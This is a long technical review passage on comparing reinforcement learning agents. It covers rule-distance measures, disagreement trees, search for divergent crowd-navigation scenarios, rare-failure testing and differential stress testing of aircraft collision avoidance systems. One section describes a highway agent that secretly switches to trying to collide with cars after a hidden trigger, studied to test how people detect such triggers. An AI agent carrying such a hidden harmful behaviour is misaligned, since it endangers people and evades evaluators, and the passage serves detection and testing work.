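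semantic distance = 1 − |A₁ ∩ A₂| / |A₁ ∪ A₂|

The semantic distance is averaged over many states. Suppose one driving program brakes if the gap is below 20 metres and another brakes if it is below 21. The two rules share no conditions, so the syntactic distance for braking is 1, the maximum. But the programs act differently only when the gap is between 20 and 21 metres, so the semantic distance is close to 0. The semantic distance is more relevant to a buyer.

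Agents can also disagree often when their extracted rules don't conflict. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) extracted rules from eight agents that had learned separately to balance a pole on a moving cart by pushing the cart left or right. On average, two agents shared 56% of their combined rules. One pair shared 58%, and their rules never recommended different actions under the same condition. Yet on 10,000 new states, these two agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time. Always guessing each agent's most common action would have been right 51.3% of the time.

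One reason is that Liu's rules came from all of training, when the agents chose their actions partly at random, while the test used the finished agents' preferred actions. The rules also divided each feature into only four ranges, so states that fell in the same ranges could still be quite different to the agents. The agents were also unequal in an earlier test, where one reached the maximum score of 500 and the other averaged 131. The result is a reason to be cautious about comparing rules instead of agents, but it does not show how often the two comparisons give different results.

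Veronese and colleagues also applied their measures to a game in which two defenders try to stay close to a target and keep an attacker away from it. The attacker does not know which of two landmarks is the target. As expected, the semantic distance between the attacker and the defenders was high. But the distance between the two defenders was nearly as high, even though they had the same goal. The researchers think each defender probably covered a different landmark.

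That explanation is plausible, but the study lacks a baseline like the comparison of twins in the merging experiment. Veronese and colleagues could have learned two programs from separate recordings of the same defender and measured the distance between them. If that distance were also high, the distance between teammates would be weak evidence of teamwork. Another simple check would be to watch which landmark each defender covers.

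The distance between opponents is also hard to interpret, because some terms mean different things for the two sides. "Agent 0" is the attacker in a defender's rules but a defender in the attacker's rules. Part of the measured distance may therefore come from this difference in vocabulary.

A more basic problem is that the programs can describe the agents poorly. In the warehouse task, the final programs recommended the action that the agent took only about 30% of the time. This measure is lenient, since a program that recommended all four available actions in every state would score 100%. The semantic distance between the two warehouse agents' programs fell during training for most actions. This suggests that the agents became more alike, but the trend needs to be confirmed using the agents' own actions, because the programs miss most of them.

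### Applying rules to new states

A tree gives an answer for every state, including states the agent has never visited. This is an advantage over clips only if the answer is right. A method given examples of a car braking at gaps of 5, 10 and 15 metres may produce the rule "brake if the gap is below 20", but the car might not brake at 2 metres if it never encountered such a small gap in training.

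Tappler and colleagues' experiments show how easily a reader could extend a rule too far. They rotated rules taken from their DQN agents, so that a rule about avoiding a wall to the north also covered walls to the east, south and west, and then forced the agents to obey the rotated rules. Depending on the level, this significantly raised the reward in 8% to 16% of the tests, compared with at most 4% for randomly generated rules. In these cases, the agents had apparently learned something sensible for one direction but not fully for the others. A reader who saw only the original rule would probably assume that the agent avoided all walls equally well.

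Rules can also fit less well when the environment changes. Veronese and colleagues learned rules in a warehouse with 32 shelves and tested them on recordings from one with 80. The rules matched the agents' actions less often in the larger warehouse, although the rules for loading a shelf still matched fairly well. In the game with the attacker, moving the landmarks closer together or further apart made less difference.

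*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) reports a similar problem with neural networks that process brackets and computer code. Simplified versions of the networks matched the originals well on familiar kinds of data but less well on new kinds. Sometimes only the original handled the new data correctly, and sometimes only the simplified version did. A simplified version that outperforms the original is more dangerous for a buyer, because a set of rules could make an agent look more reliable than it is. The study did not test reinforcement learning agents or simplify networks into rules, so the size of the problem may differ there.

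If the agents are available, a developer can test a rule by constructing states that it covers and running both policies on them. Even a wrong contrastive tree is useful here, because each leaf is a specific claim to check. For example, the developer could place both players at 100 positions on the left side of the maze and count how often Bob goes right and Alice does not.

### How a small error can hide a difference

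A highly accurate tree can still leave out important differences. Narayanan and colleagues required their trees to match the policy in at least 99% of tested states, which was strict enough for a study of how people read trees. But a 20 × 20 maze has 400 squares, so if Bob acted differently from Alice in only four of them, a tree with the single leaf "same as Alice" would be 99% accurate. A driving agent that makes one decision a second makes 36,000 in ten hours. A tree with a 1% error rate would get 360 of those decisions wrong, and they could include every emergency.

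Comparing two separate sets of rules makes this worse. Let ε_A and ε_B be the shares of states in which each set gives the wrong action for its agent. The rules can be wrong about whether the agents disagree only where at least one set is wrong, so:

|estimated disagreement rate − true disagreement rate| ≤ ε_A + ε_B

If both sets are 99% accurate, the estimate can be off by two percentage points. Two agents that disagree in 0.5% of states could then appear to agree everywhere, or to disagree five times as often as they really do.

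An alternative is to fit a single decision tree to the disagreements. *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) applies this to pairs of binary classifiers, such as models that approve or reject loans. Its method, DeltaXplainer, labels each case by whether the two classifiers agree, trains a tree to predict that label, and keeps the branches that lead to disagreement. It needs only the classifiers' outputs, so the same idea would work for two agents that choose actions in the same states.

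The method works well when the disagreements are common and close together. In one test with artificial loan data, the second classifier was trained on data with sharp shifts in some values. A single rule with two conditions, covering about 6% of cases, captured every disagreement.

When the researchers added slight noise to the data instead, the disagreements were rare and scattered. The tree was still 99% accurate, but it identified only 12% of the disagreements, and about four in five of the cases it labelled as disagreements were false alarms. Its high accuracy came almost entirely from the many cases where the classifiers agreed.

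Making the explanation easier to read hid even more. The unrestricted tree produced about 14 rules on average. When Rida and colleagues required each leaf to cover at least 1% of the training cases, which normally leads to fewer and broader rules, the method produced none, although the classifiers still disagreed. Tappler and colleagues' requirement that a rule apply in at least 1% of states carries the same risk, because the rules may omit how an agent behaves in a rare emergency.

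A developer should therefore report recall, the share of known disagreements that the rules capture, alongside accuracy. Giving disagreements more weight when fitting the tree could raise recall, but it would also produce more false alarms. Recall counts only the disagreements in the data, so a tree with perfect recall can still miss disagreements in states that were not recorded.

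## Searching for diverging scenarios in crowd navigation

Clips and rules both depend on which situations the agents happened to go through. A search can instead create situations in which two agents behave differently. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used such a search to compare robots that had to cross a crowd without touching anyone. Unlike DISAGREEMENTS, this method also works for agents with continuous controls, such as an exact speed and direction.

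### Why different actions stop being informative

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, designed the robot's neural network and trained it in a simulated square of 12 by 12 metres. At each step, the robot chooses a velocity along each side of the square, and the simulator moves it accordingly:

new position = old position + velocity × length of the step

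Suppose one robot chooses velocities of 0.80 and 0.10 metres per second, and another chooses 0.79 and 0.11. These are different actions, but after a quarter-second step the robots are less than 4 millimetres apart. As in the earlier steering-wheel example, nearly every state becomes a disagreement state.

Du and colleagues point out that if only velocities differing by more than a tolerance, ε, count as a disagreement, the choice of ε can greatly affect the clips, and someone has to tune it by hand for each task. Even within one task, a single value can give poor results, because small differences matter if they last. A difference of 0.1 metres per second puts two robots a metre apart after ten seconds, while a difference of 1 metre per second that lasts for a single step separates them by only 25 centimetres. A tolerance of 0.5 metres per second would ignore the first difference and count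 the second.

Researchers can avoid choosing a tolerance by hand if they compare the gap between two policies with the variation within one of them. *Outcome-Conditioned End-Effector Geometry Across Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) does this for policies that control a robot's hand. It measures how far the hand's path under policy A from one starting state is from two paths that begin at a second starting state, one under A and one under B. If B's path is further away, the extra distance reflects the change of policy rather than the change of starting state. Over 2,584 comparisons of successful runs, the extra distance was positive overall. This method helps researchers judge the size of a difference, but it doesn't find the situations that produce large ones.

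Du and colleagues score whole trajectories instead of using disagreement states. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also measures distance over action sequences, but does so to find small changes that would have given a single agent a better outcome.

### Two robots in the same crowd

The method runs two copies of the simulator, one for each robot. Both copies start in the same state, and the ten simulated people move the same way in both. Once those movements are fixed, nothing in the simulator is random, so any difference between the copies comes from the robots. Each robot completes the whole scenario itself, so neither is the leader.

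An algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search chooses how the crowd moves. It builds a tree of possible movements and uses trial runs to estimate how much reward each branch leads to. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, explain, it concentrates on promising branches but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. The search works as follows:

1. The method resets both copies to the starting state.
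2. The tree search chooses the crowd's next movement, and both copies carry it out.
3. Each robot responds according to its own policy, and the search receives a reward based on how much the robots differ.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the run ends or reaches a time limit.
5. The method adds up the rewards, stores the run if it is among the best so far, and starts again.

Random sampling would cover very few of the possible scenarios. In a related highway experiment, *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) used a tree search to choose one of five actions for each of the eight cars nearest to the agent. That gives 5⁸, or 390,625, combinations at every step.

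Keeping the two crowds identical is easy only if people ignore the robots. If people stepped aside for one robot but not the other, the two copies of the simulation would soon contain different crowds. In the simulator of Liu and colleagues, people avoid one another but not the robot, so that the robot doesn't learn to force its way through. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real pedestrians do react to robots.

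### Measuring how far the robots diverge

The search reward has two main parts. The first is the action divergence, which compares the robots' actions at one step:

d_a = Σᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the components of the two robots' actions, such as their velocities along each side of the square. The second part is the end-state divergence, which compares the robots' states when the run ends:

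d_s = Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the features of the two final states, such as the robots' positions. The combined reward depends on how far the run has got:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Neither robot has reached its goal, and time remains | d_a |
| At least one robot has reached its goal | α · d_s |
| Time has run out, and neither robot has reached its goal | β · h |

The term h is an optional extra score that a designer can add to guide the search, and α and β are weights.

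Action divergence alone would favour the wrong runs, because two robots can keep taking opposite actions and still end up in the same place. Suppose two robots move forward at the same speed for 40 steps of 0.25 seconds each. In the first run, they swerve in opposite directions at 0.5 metres per second and swap directions at every step. In the second, one goes straight to the goal while the other drifts steadily to one side at 0.5 metres per second. In the table, the end state includes only position.

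| | Opposite swerves | Steady drift |
|---|---|---|
| Action divergence at each step | 1² = 1 | 0.5² = 0.25 |
| Total over 40 steps | 40 | 10 |
| Distance apart at the end | 0 metres | 5 metres |
| End-state divergence | 0 | 25 |
| Combined score if α = 1 | 40 | 35 |
| Combined score if α = 2 | 40 | 60 |

In the first run, the robots are never more than 25 centimetres apart, and a viewer would see them both wobbling along the same line. In the second run, their paths really differ. With a tolerance of 0.6 metres per second, every step of the first run would have counted as a disagreement, and no step of the second.

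The combined score ranks the drift higher only if α is above 1.2. The method therefore replaces one hand-set number with another, α, and Du and colleagues do not report the value they used.

The formula also favours clips that show one robot at the goal while the other is far away. The end-state divergence counts only once a robot has arrived, and both robots have the same goal, so it is roughly the square of the distance the other robot still has to travel. A viewer can easily read such a clip as a win and a loss.

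Unlike the last-state score, this reward doesn't use the agents' Q-values, so opposing preferences can't cancel out, and a buyer could compare two finished products as long as both run in the simulator.

### What people saw in the clips

Du and colleagues compared three snapshots of one robot, saved at different points in its training. The snapshots' mean rewards provided a known ranking. The reward function used by Liu and colleagues helps to interpret these means. It gives 10 points for reaching the goal and 2 points for each metre of progress towards it, and deducts 20 points for a collision and a little for passing within 25 centimetres of someone.

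If the goal is 6 metres away, a successful run earns about 22 points, while a collision halfway leaves the robot with about −14. The last column below estimates how often each robot failed, assuming all its lost points came from such collisions. The estimates are rough because Du and colleagues did not report failure rates.

| Robot | Training steps | Mean reward | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
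| Worst | 5.0 million | 10.0 | 33% |
| Middle | 7.4 million | 16.5 | 15% |
| Best | 12 million | 21.5 | 1% |

For each pair of robots, the researchers ran the search in two scenarios, one from the bottom left corner to the top right and the other from the top left to the bottom right. They kept only the highest-scoring run each time, which gave six clips. For comparison, they made six clips by choosing the crowd's movements uniformly at random.

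They recruited 40 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first part, participants watched clips of two robots heading for the same goal and picked the better one. In the second, they watched clips of all three pairs and ranked the robots.

| | Searched clips | Random clips | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the better robot of a pair | 95% (114 of 120) | 54% (65 of 120) | 50% |
| Ranked all three correctly | 65% (26 of 40) | 30% (12 of 40) | 17% |
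| Rated the choice between two robots "very easy" | 56% | 28% | |
| Rated it "very hard" | 0% | 8% | |

Both kinds of clip showed two robots in the same crowd, so the gain came from the choice of clips and not from seeing the robots together. But the experiment does not show that the tree search was necessary. Sampling thousands of random crowds and keeping the run with the highest divergence might have worked just as well, and would be much simpler for a developer to use.

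The full rankings were less accurate than expected from the pairwise answers. If people judged each of the three pairs correctly 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, 86% of the rankings would have been correct, but only 65% were. Ranking three robots may be harder, as Du and colleagues suggest, or some clips may have been less clear in the second part, where participants saw different start and goal positions.

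### Why search helped most with the two best robots

After ranking the robots, participants said whether neighbouring ones had been easy to tell apart. The table gives the approximate share who agreed that they were.

| Pair, as ranked by the participant | Searched clips | Random clips |
|---|---|---|
| Worst and middle | 70% | 80% |
| Middle and best | 80% | 35% |

A weak robot makes mistakes in many crowds, so a random clip has a good chance of showing one. When both robots are good, they succeed in most crowds, so random clips show little difference between them. Assuming independent failures at the rates estimated above, the worst and middle robots would both succeed in 56% of random crowds, and the middle and best robots would both succeed in 84%. The search needs only one crowd in which the two robots behave very differently, so it can still produce a clear contrast when such crowds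 are rare.

These ratings measure how easy the task felt, not how accurate people were, and Du and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for each pair. Participants also rated pairs according to their own rankings, and 28 of the 40 rankings based on random clips were wrong. Many people were therefore not rating the pair that was actually the middle and best robots. The explanation is plausible, but accuracy for each pair would test it better.

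### When the most divergent clip misleads

Neither divergence formula accounts for which robot does better. Swapping the robots does not change the score, so a run in which the better robot fails can score as high as one in which the weaker robot fails.

Suppose the middle robot gets stuck in 15% of crowds and the best robot in 1%, independently of each other. In about 14.9% of crowds, only the middle robot gets stuck, and in about 0.9%, only the best robot does. If a developer picked a random clip from the crowds in which just one robot gets stuck, it would show the best robot doing better about 95% of the time.

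The search picks the most extreme clip instead. If the middle robot usually gets stuck 3 metres from the goal, the end-state divergence is about 9. If the best robot once freezes 8 metres away, the divergence is 64. If the action divergences are similar, the search would return the second clip, even though the best robot fails this way in fewer than one crowd in a hundred. A buyer would see the best robot standing still while the other robot reached the goal, and would probably readily choose the other robot.

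A similar problem arises when two robots are equally good. One might pass to the left of a pedestrian and the other to the right, and they would then meet different parts of the crowd. A tiny difference in policy can therefore lead to a large difference in outcome. The search would find the most extreme example, and viewers might conclude that one robot was better. Unlike Gajcin and colleagues, who used twins, Du and colleagues did not test equally skilled robots.

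The crowd in the clip may also be unrealistic. Lee and colleagues note that a search can almost always produce a failure if the surroundings may do anything, for example if an oncoming car can swerve into the agent's lane at the last moment. Their search therefore favours likely events, whereas the reward used by Du and colleagues has no term for how likely the crowd's movements are. Adding one may be difficult because, as Du and Driggs-Campbell explain, it requires a probability model for everyone in the scene, which may be infeasible when people's actions depend on one another.

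*SPHINX* (2026) offers a more limited safeguard for driving tests, excluding scenarios in which the agent cannot avoid a crash. Comparing two robots provides some of this protection automatically, because the end-state divergence counts only if at least one robot reaches the goal. But the crowd could still close in on a spot that only the other robot happens to be crossing.

Even randomly chosen clips would not show how often each robot fails among real pedestrians, because Du and colleagues sampled the crowd's movements uniformly, and real people do not choose their movements that way.

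### How often this might happen

The study contains 120 pairwise answers about searched clips, but these cover only six clips, with about 20 answers each. Only six answers were wrong, so every clip probably made the better robot look better to most viewers. That is encouraging, but a method that produced misleading clips 39% of the time would still produce six good ones in a row about 5% of the time. The clips also came from only three snapshots of one robot, so they are not six independent tests.

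Solomon and colleagues' policy-update experiment provides some evidence that extreme examples can help. People who saw the board with the largest score difference ended up with better agents after five rounds of updates than people who saw random boards (average scores of 9.77 versus 9.02, p = 0.037). But the researchers did not report how often the extreme board favoured the policy that was worse on average.

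Research on language models suggests that choosing several varied cases of extreme disagreement is safer than choosing one. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compared seven models on school mathematics. For each pair, it selected ten questions on which the models' answers differed most, with a penalty for choosing similar questions. The resulting ranking matched one based on about 8,000 questions, except that the two weakest models swapped places. With ten random questions per pair, the second-best model ranked fifth.

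In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to reward models, which score language models' answers during training. Five extreme cases per pair of models gave nearly the same ranking as 100, but this ranking differed substantially from that of an established benchmark. Luo and colleagues see this as evidence that the benchmark overestimates some models. The difference could also arise because models perform differently on the most contentious cases than on ordinary ones. The similar rankings from 5 and 100 cases can't rule this out, since both samples consist of extreme cases.

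Du and colleagues' method stores several high-scoring runs, so it could easily show more than one. However, it has no rule to keep them varied, so the best runs may be nearly identical. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for failures tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe.

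More clips would still not reveal how common a failure is. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure and estimating its probability as separate tasks. A developer could do both by showing the clip found by the search and stating how often each robot reached the goal in 1,000 realistic crowds.

Researchers would not need to recruit participants to measure how often the search produces a misleading clip. They could train 100 pairs of robots, establish which robot in each pair is better over many ordinary runs, and count how often the most divergent clip shows the better robot failing while the other succeeds.

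## Rare differences that sampling misses in aircraft collision avoidance

Two driving agents can behave alike for a thousand trips and then do opposite things on a patch of ice. Comparing them in simulated episodes reveals this difference only if at least one episode includes ice. The problem is extreme in aircraft collision avoidance, where systems almost never fail, but engineers replacing an old system need to know where the new one does worse.

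### What a few runs can rule out

Suppose a difference between two agents has probability p of appearing in any one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that it appears in none of n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, ten runs will all miss the difference about 90% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904.

The same formula gives an upper limit, at the 95% level, on the rate of a difference that did not appear in any run. For ten runs, the number of episodes that DISAGREEMENTS simulates for each leader, the limit is about 26%, because (1 − p)¹⁰, the chance of seeing no difference, falls to 5% at that rate. For a larger number of runs n, the limit is close to 3/n.

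| Chance per run | Chance that ten runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | about 30,000 |

These numbers hold only if the simulator produces each situation as often as it occurs in the real world. If the simulator has no icy roads, p is zero there, and extra runs will not help.

### Which disagreements change the return

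A rare disagreement may or may not matter to someone choosing between two agents. A result known as the performance difference lemma shows how much each disagreement contributes to the gap in return. Let J(A) and J(B) be the expected returns of two deterministic policies under the same reward formula. Then:

J(A) − J(B) = Σₛ d_A(s) · [Q_B(s, A(s)) − Q_B(s, B(s))]

A(s) and B(s) are the actions the two policies choose in state s. The weight d_A(s) is the expected number of visits to s when A leads, with later visits discounted by γ. Q_B is the true expected return from taking an action and then following B, whereas the Q-values in earlier sections were an agent's own estimates.

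We can show this by handing decisions from B to A one at a time. At first, B makes every decision in the episode. Then A makes the first decision and B the rest, then A makes the first two, and so on. Handing A the decision at step t changes the return by γᵗ times the term in brackets, for the state A has reached by then. These changes add up to J(A) − J(B).

The term in brackets is the advantage of A's action. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines advantage as an action's Q-value minus the value of the state. The term is zero wherever A and B choose the same action, so only states where they disagree contribute to the gap in return, each weighted by how often A visits it.

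Measures that ignore how often the agents visit each state can therefore mislead. Sun and colleagues measure the distance between two policies by the largest difference in their action probabilities in any state. Two deterministic policies that disagree in just one state reach the maximum on this measure, even if neither ever visits that state. The terms in the sum can also cancel, so equal returns don't show that the disagreements are harmless.

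Suppose agent A differs from agent B in two ways. Behind slow cars, A brakes late and loses 1 point in one run in ten. On ice, A crashes and loses 1,000 points in one run in ten thousand. Each difference adds 0.1 points to the average gap in return between the agents. But a sample of ten runs has a 65% chance of including the late braking and a 0.1% chance of including the crash.

The average return is also a poor way to detect the crash. The loss per run has a variance of about 100 for the crash and 0.09 for late braking, so estimating the average loss from the crash to the same precision takes about 1,100 times as many runs. Reporting the frequency and severity of each difference separately would help a taxi company, which may consider a rare crash much worse than frequent late braking even when the formula gives them equal weight.

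### Why a summary leaves a difference out

Rarity is only one reason an important difference can be missing from a summary. The table lists four causes, using the driving agents as an example.

| Cause | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Neither agent reaches the state | No simulated trip includes ice | More runs, or a search for such states |
| Only the other agent reaches the state | A keeps to the right lane, so an episode it leads never shows A in the left lane | Letting each agent lead in turn |
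| The branch ends too soon | B closes in on a slow car but would hit it only after the clip ends | Longer branches |
| The ranking puts the difference too low | The method finds the crash on ice, but five other clips score higher | A larger summary budget or a different score |

A developer needs to know which cause applies, because a remedy for one can make another worse. Running ten times as many episodes makes the algorithm more likely to encounter the ice, but it also produces about ten times as many disagreements for the same five places in the summary. If the score doesn't reflect how much the crash matters, the crash may become less likely to appear there.

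Longer branches have a cost too, since they take more computation and can make it unclear which decision caused the outcome.

The second cause matters even though the lemma needs only the states that A visits. The lemma uses exact values of Q_B, which include everything that happens to B later, but a short clip doesn't show all of that. If A turns off before a dangerous bridge and B crosses it, the disagreement at the turning accounts for the whole difference in return, but a viewer who sees only the turning doesn't find out about the bridge.

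### How random testing missed falls and crashes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, showed that random testing can miss catastrophic failures even when it is as extensive as the training. They tested two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car on randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell.

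The standing agent trained for about 300,000 episodes. In the median case, the finished agent fell once in 110,000 episodes. A random test of 300,000 episodes would miss every fall with probability (1 − 1/110,000)^300,000, or about 6.5%. A test of 10,000 episodes, which many developers would consider thorough, would miss every fall 91% of the time.

To find failures faster, Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict an agent's chance of failure from the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the position of the joints. The finished agents failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so they trained it on records of the same agents earlier in training, when failures were more common. The search then drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

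| Agent | Random episodes per failure found | Episodes with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 |

These figures are medians over five agents of each kind. For the standing agents, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, not counting the 70 minutes it took to train the predictor.

The researchers also tried the simpler method of restarting the agent from the conditions in which it had failed during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none for one standing agent, which had apparently learned to handle those starting positions while still failing from others. A developer who tests a new version only on the old version's known failures could miss other failures in the same way.

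Choosing difficult cases makes failures look more common than they are, so an estimate of the failure rate has to correct for that choice. Uesato and colleagues weighted each failure by how often its starting conditions would normally occur, relative to how often the test used them. If a test includes a certain kind of track ten times as often as normal, each crash on it counts as a tenth of a crash. To estimate the true rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, the standing agent needed 15,000 episodes with this method and 510,000 with random testing. The driving agent needed 750 episodes with this method and 11,000 with random testing.

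Uesato and colleagues tried to identify the most reliable of 50 versions of the standing agent, taken from different points in training. By the end of random testing, 36 had never fallen, so the results gave no reason to prefer one of those 36 over another. Using the predictor, the researchers selected a version that was more than three times as robust, measured by the expected number of episodes before a fall.

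The method works only if the finished agent's failures resemble its earlier ones. The predictor could miss a new kind of failure, and the estimated risk would then usually be too low. Running random tests alongside the guided ones ensures that the method needs at most about twice as many tests as random testing alone. The method also needs training records, which a taxi company buying a finished car would probably lack. The developer has them, and could adapt the method to compare two agents by training the predictor on cases where one agent failed and the other did not.

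A tester with a complete model of the environment doesn't have to wait for the agent to reach a state. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) uses such a model to calculate the highest and lowest probability of staying safe from each state, over everything the agent might do. Its algorithm ranks states by how much the choice of action affects the highest probability. It then checks what the agent does in the top-ranked states, rules out the other actions there, and recalculates both probabilities.

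The two limits move closer together with each round. If the lower limit for a state is high enough, the agent is provably safe from that state under the model, even though the algorithm has not checked every decision. The limits could also show which of two agents is safer in some states. If A's lower limit in a state is above B's upper limit, A is safer from that state whatever either agent does in the states not yet checked. But the method needs the probability of every transition, which is hard to supply for a busy road.

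### Behaviour that changes after a trigger

A rare difference may have a precise cause that a person could test for. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) studied this with highway agents that switched policies after a trigger. One drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. From then on, it tried to collide with other cars.

Such an agent would act the same as a normal one in every run without the trigger. If the trigger came up in 1% of runs, a sample of ten episodes would miss it 90% of the time, and a comparison with the normal agent would then show no disagreements. The agent can also act differently in the same traffic depending on what happened earlier, so a simulator that resets the cars for each branch must also reset which policy the agent is following.

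ASQ-IT lets a user search a library of recorded trips. The user picks a starting situation, an ending situation and an optional condition from menus, such as "starts in lane 1 behind a car and ends in lane 4". The software translates these choices into a logical formula and returns matching clips. The highway version allows 30,000 queries. In a first study, 40 people recruited online answered six questions about what queries meant. About 90% of the answers to four of the questions were right, but many people struggled with the optional conditions.

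In the second study, 13 graduate students looked for the triggers. Eight used ASQ-IT, and the other five could browse 40 clips selected by a version of HIGHLIGHTS. For the colliding agent, participants first watched two example clips and guessed the trigger, then used their system to check the guess. An exact answer earned 3 points, a first guess that listed the exact trigger among others earned 2, and a partly correct answer earned 1.

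| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for the first guess | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for the final answer | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| Exact final answer | 4 people | 1 person |
| Average number of clips watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The ASQ-IT group improved after watching fewer clips than the HIGHLIGHTS group, which got worse. Three HIGHLIGHTS participants abandoned the right trigger for one that was too general. To test whether both the lane and the neighbouring car mattered, they needed to see the agent above a car in another lane, but they could not ask for that. One said that even 100 videos wouldn't help, because "I need to refute". Participants also complained that the clips focused on moments near a crash and often left out what led up to it.

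The sample is too small to establish that ASQ-IT works better. If the two systems were equally good, ASQ-IT would still lead by at least this much in exact answers about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started with better guesses, so it had less room to improve. The difference in how people worked is more convincing, since Amitai and colleagues recorded ASQ-IT users forming a guess, requesting clips that could disprove it, and revising it.

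The participants had considerable help, because they knew that a trigger existed and the menus included it. ASQ-IT also searches only recorded trips. It can help with differences that a ranking puts too low, but finding a trigger that never occurred in the recordings requires new simulations.

### Two collision avoidance systems under the same seeds

Engineers faced the problem of unreached states when they compared two generations of aircraft collision avoidance systems. The older one, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), follows rules that experts wrote. It projects the paths of two aircraft forward and tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off if the aircraft would come too close. The newer one, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), gives the same kinds of instruction but takes them from a table of costs. A computer calculated this table by solving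 a Markov decision process with large penalties for collisions and smaller ones for alerts (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*).

The main measure of safety is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. A developer could simulate random encounters and count these collisions, but Katz and colleagues point out that if the probability were one in a billion, the developer would need to simulate billions of encounters. Cases in which ACAS X fails and TCAS succeeds are even rarer than ACAS X failures overall.

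*Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searches for such cases by running two copies of a simulator, one in which both aircraft have ACAS X and one in which both have TCAS. Both copies start with the aircraft in the same positions and receive the same random seeds, which are numbers that fix a simulation's random draws so that reusing a seed reproduces them exactly.

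The seeds determine how the pilots turn, climb and descend when they have no instruction to follow. The simulated pilots obey every instruction exactly, starting five seconds after the first and three seconds after each later one. The sensors have no noise. As long as ACAS X and TCAS give the same instructions, the two copies remain identical. Once the instructions differ, the aircraft fly to different places, and the same seed can lead to different movements in each copy.

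Comparing ACAS X with itself would therefore never produce a difference, whereas separate random draws could make two identical systems appear to differ. But chance can still affect the outcome after the first different instruction, for example if one of the TCAS aircraft happens to turn away just in time. A developer could check for this by rerunning each case many times with new seeds from the moment the instructions diverge.

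As in the crowd experiments, a version of Monte Carlo tree search controls both copies and learns from a reward based on both. Here the search chooses a seed for each second, whereas in those experiments it chose the crowd's movements.

The search does not need access to either system's internal state, which was hidden in the compiled programs that Lee and colleagues had from the US Federal Aviation Administration. It returns to an earlier moment by replaying the same seeds from the beginning.

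### Rewarding a failure in only one system

The reward has three parts for an encounter that is still running or has just ended:

R = [result for ACAS X] − [result for TCAS] + [log p₁ + log p₂ at each step]

The result for a system is a fixed bonus R_E if there is a near collision and −d otherwise, where d is the closest distance between the two aircraft. The search receives each result once, when that copy ends. p₁ and p₂ are the probability densities of what happened at each step in the two copies. They count only while neither copy has had a near collision and time remains.

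The table shows the rewards from the first two parts, with an invented bonus of 10,000 and distances in feet.

| With ACAS X | With TCAS | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Near collision | 2,000 feet apart | 10,000 + 2,000 = 12,000 |
| 600 feet apart | 2,000 feet apart | −600 + 2,000 = 1,400 |
| Near collision | Near collision | 10,000 − 10,000 = 0 |
| 600 feet apart | Near collision | −600 − 10,000 = −10,600 |

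The distances guide the search before it has found any failure. Without them, almost every attempt would get the same reward, and the algorithm could not favor seeds that brought the ACAS X aircraft closer together. The bonus has to be large compared with the distances. If it were only 1,000, the reward for the first row would be 3,000, and the search could get a higher reward without any near collision by finding an encounter in which the aircraft passed 600 feet apart with ACAS X and 5,000 feet apart with TCAS.

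Adding the logarithms of the step probabilities favours scenarios that are likely to occur, because it is equivalent to multiplying those probabilities, which gives the probability of the whole sequence. The crowd search did not include such a term.

This preference is weak, though. Making a scenario a thousand times less likely in both copies lowers the reward by 2 × ln 1,000, or 13.8. If the distances are in feet, this equals about 14 feet of separation. The search will therefore accept a very unlikely scenario if it brings the ACAS X aircraft slightly closer together. Lee and colleagues intended failures to take priority over likelihood, so the likelihood term mainly helps to choose among scenarios that already contain a failure.

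They also added a strong penalty for pilots who accelerate hard against an instruction, because the ACAS X team already knew that this could cause near collisions and wanted to see other cases.

### What the search found

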